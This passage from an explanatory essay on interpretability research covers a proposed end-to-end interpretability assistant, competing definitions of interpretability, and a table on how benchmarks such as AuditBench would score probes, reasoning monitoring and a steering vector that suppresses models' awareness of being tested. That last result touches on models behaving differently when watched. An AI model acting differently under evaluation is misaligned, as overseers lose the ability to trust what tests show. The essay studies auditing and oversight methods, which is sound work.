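*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) tries to combine the two programmes. It proposes choosing tasks that nobody could do well without learning something important about a network's internal structure. Examples include predicting the results of interventions and finding neurons that switch a behaviour on and off. Researchers would then train an AI assistant on huge numbers of these tasks and design it so that people can access what it has learned.

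In an early version, the Predictive Concept Decoder, an encoder turns a model's activations into a short list of active concepts. A decoder then answers questions about the model's behaviour using only that list. People can read the list to see what the answers depend on.

According to *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, the training pushes the assistant towards a complete understanding of the model, but whether it does depends on the task. Activations contain a lot of information about the input text, and an assistant might predict much of the model's behaviour from that information alone. Predicting the effects of interventions is a better task because the same text can lead to different outcomes depending on what researchers change inside the model.

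It is also unclear how well people would understand the model, even with a very accurate assistant. The post suggests rewarding an assistant for how well a person can answer questions about the model after reading the assistant's output, perhaps with another language model standing in for the person. The score would then be a better measure of human understanding, though a language model may find explanations useful that a person does not.

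### What each definition rewards

Marks defines interpretability as requiring people to understand a model's internal computation, which excludes monitoring a model's written reasoning and using probes only as classifiers. DeepMind's team agrees that much of what it now does is not interpretability in the traditional sense, but says "semantics are unimportant" and wants researchers to use whatever works.

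The choice affects benchmark design because it determines which results count as wins and which count as baselines. The table applies each view to the same four results.

| Result | Marks's definition | DeepMind's approach | Gao's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe detects harmful requests almost perfectly | A baseline to beat | A win | Not progress by itself |
| Reading a model's reasoning explains its behaviour | A baseline to beat | A win | Not progress by itself |
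| A steering vector suppresses awareness of tests | A win if people relied on knowing what the vector represents | A win | Little progress if nobody knows why it works |
| Someone finds a correct circuit but has no use for it | Interpretability, but not yet validated by a use | No win until it supports a prediction that others can check | Progress |

DeepMind's approach suits a benchmark for people who need to choose a tool. Such a benchmark would rank all methods together by the quality of their answers. A benchmark based on Marks's definition would also have to record how people reached their answers, and include a control, such as shuffled descriptions, to check that their understanding made a difference. On AuditBench, for example, DeepMind's approach would rank the adapter that makes models report their own behaviour first, while Marks's definition would make the adapter's 59% success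 rate the score that an interpretability method has to beat.
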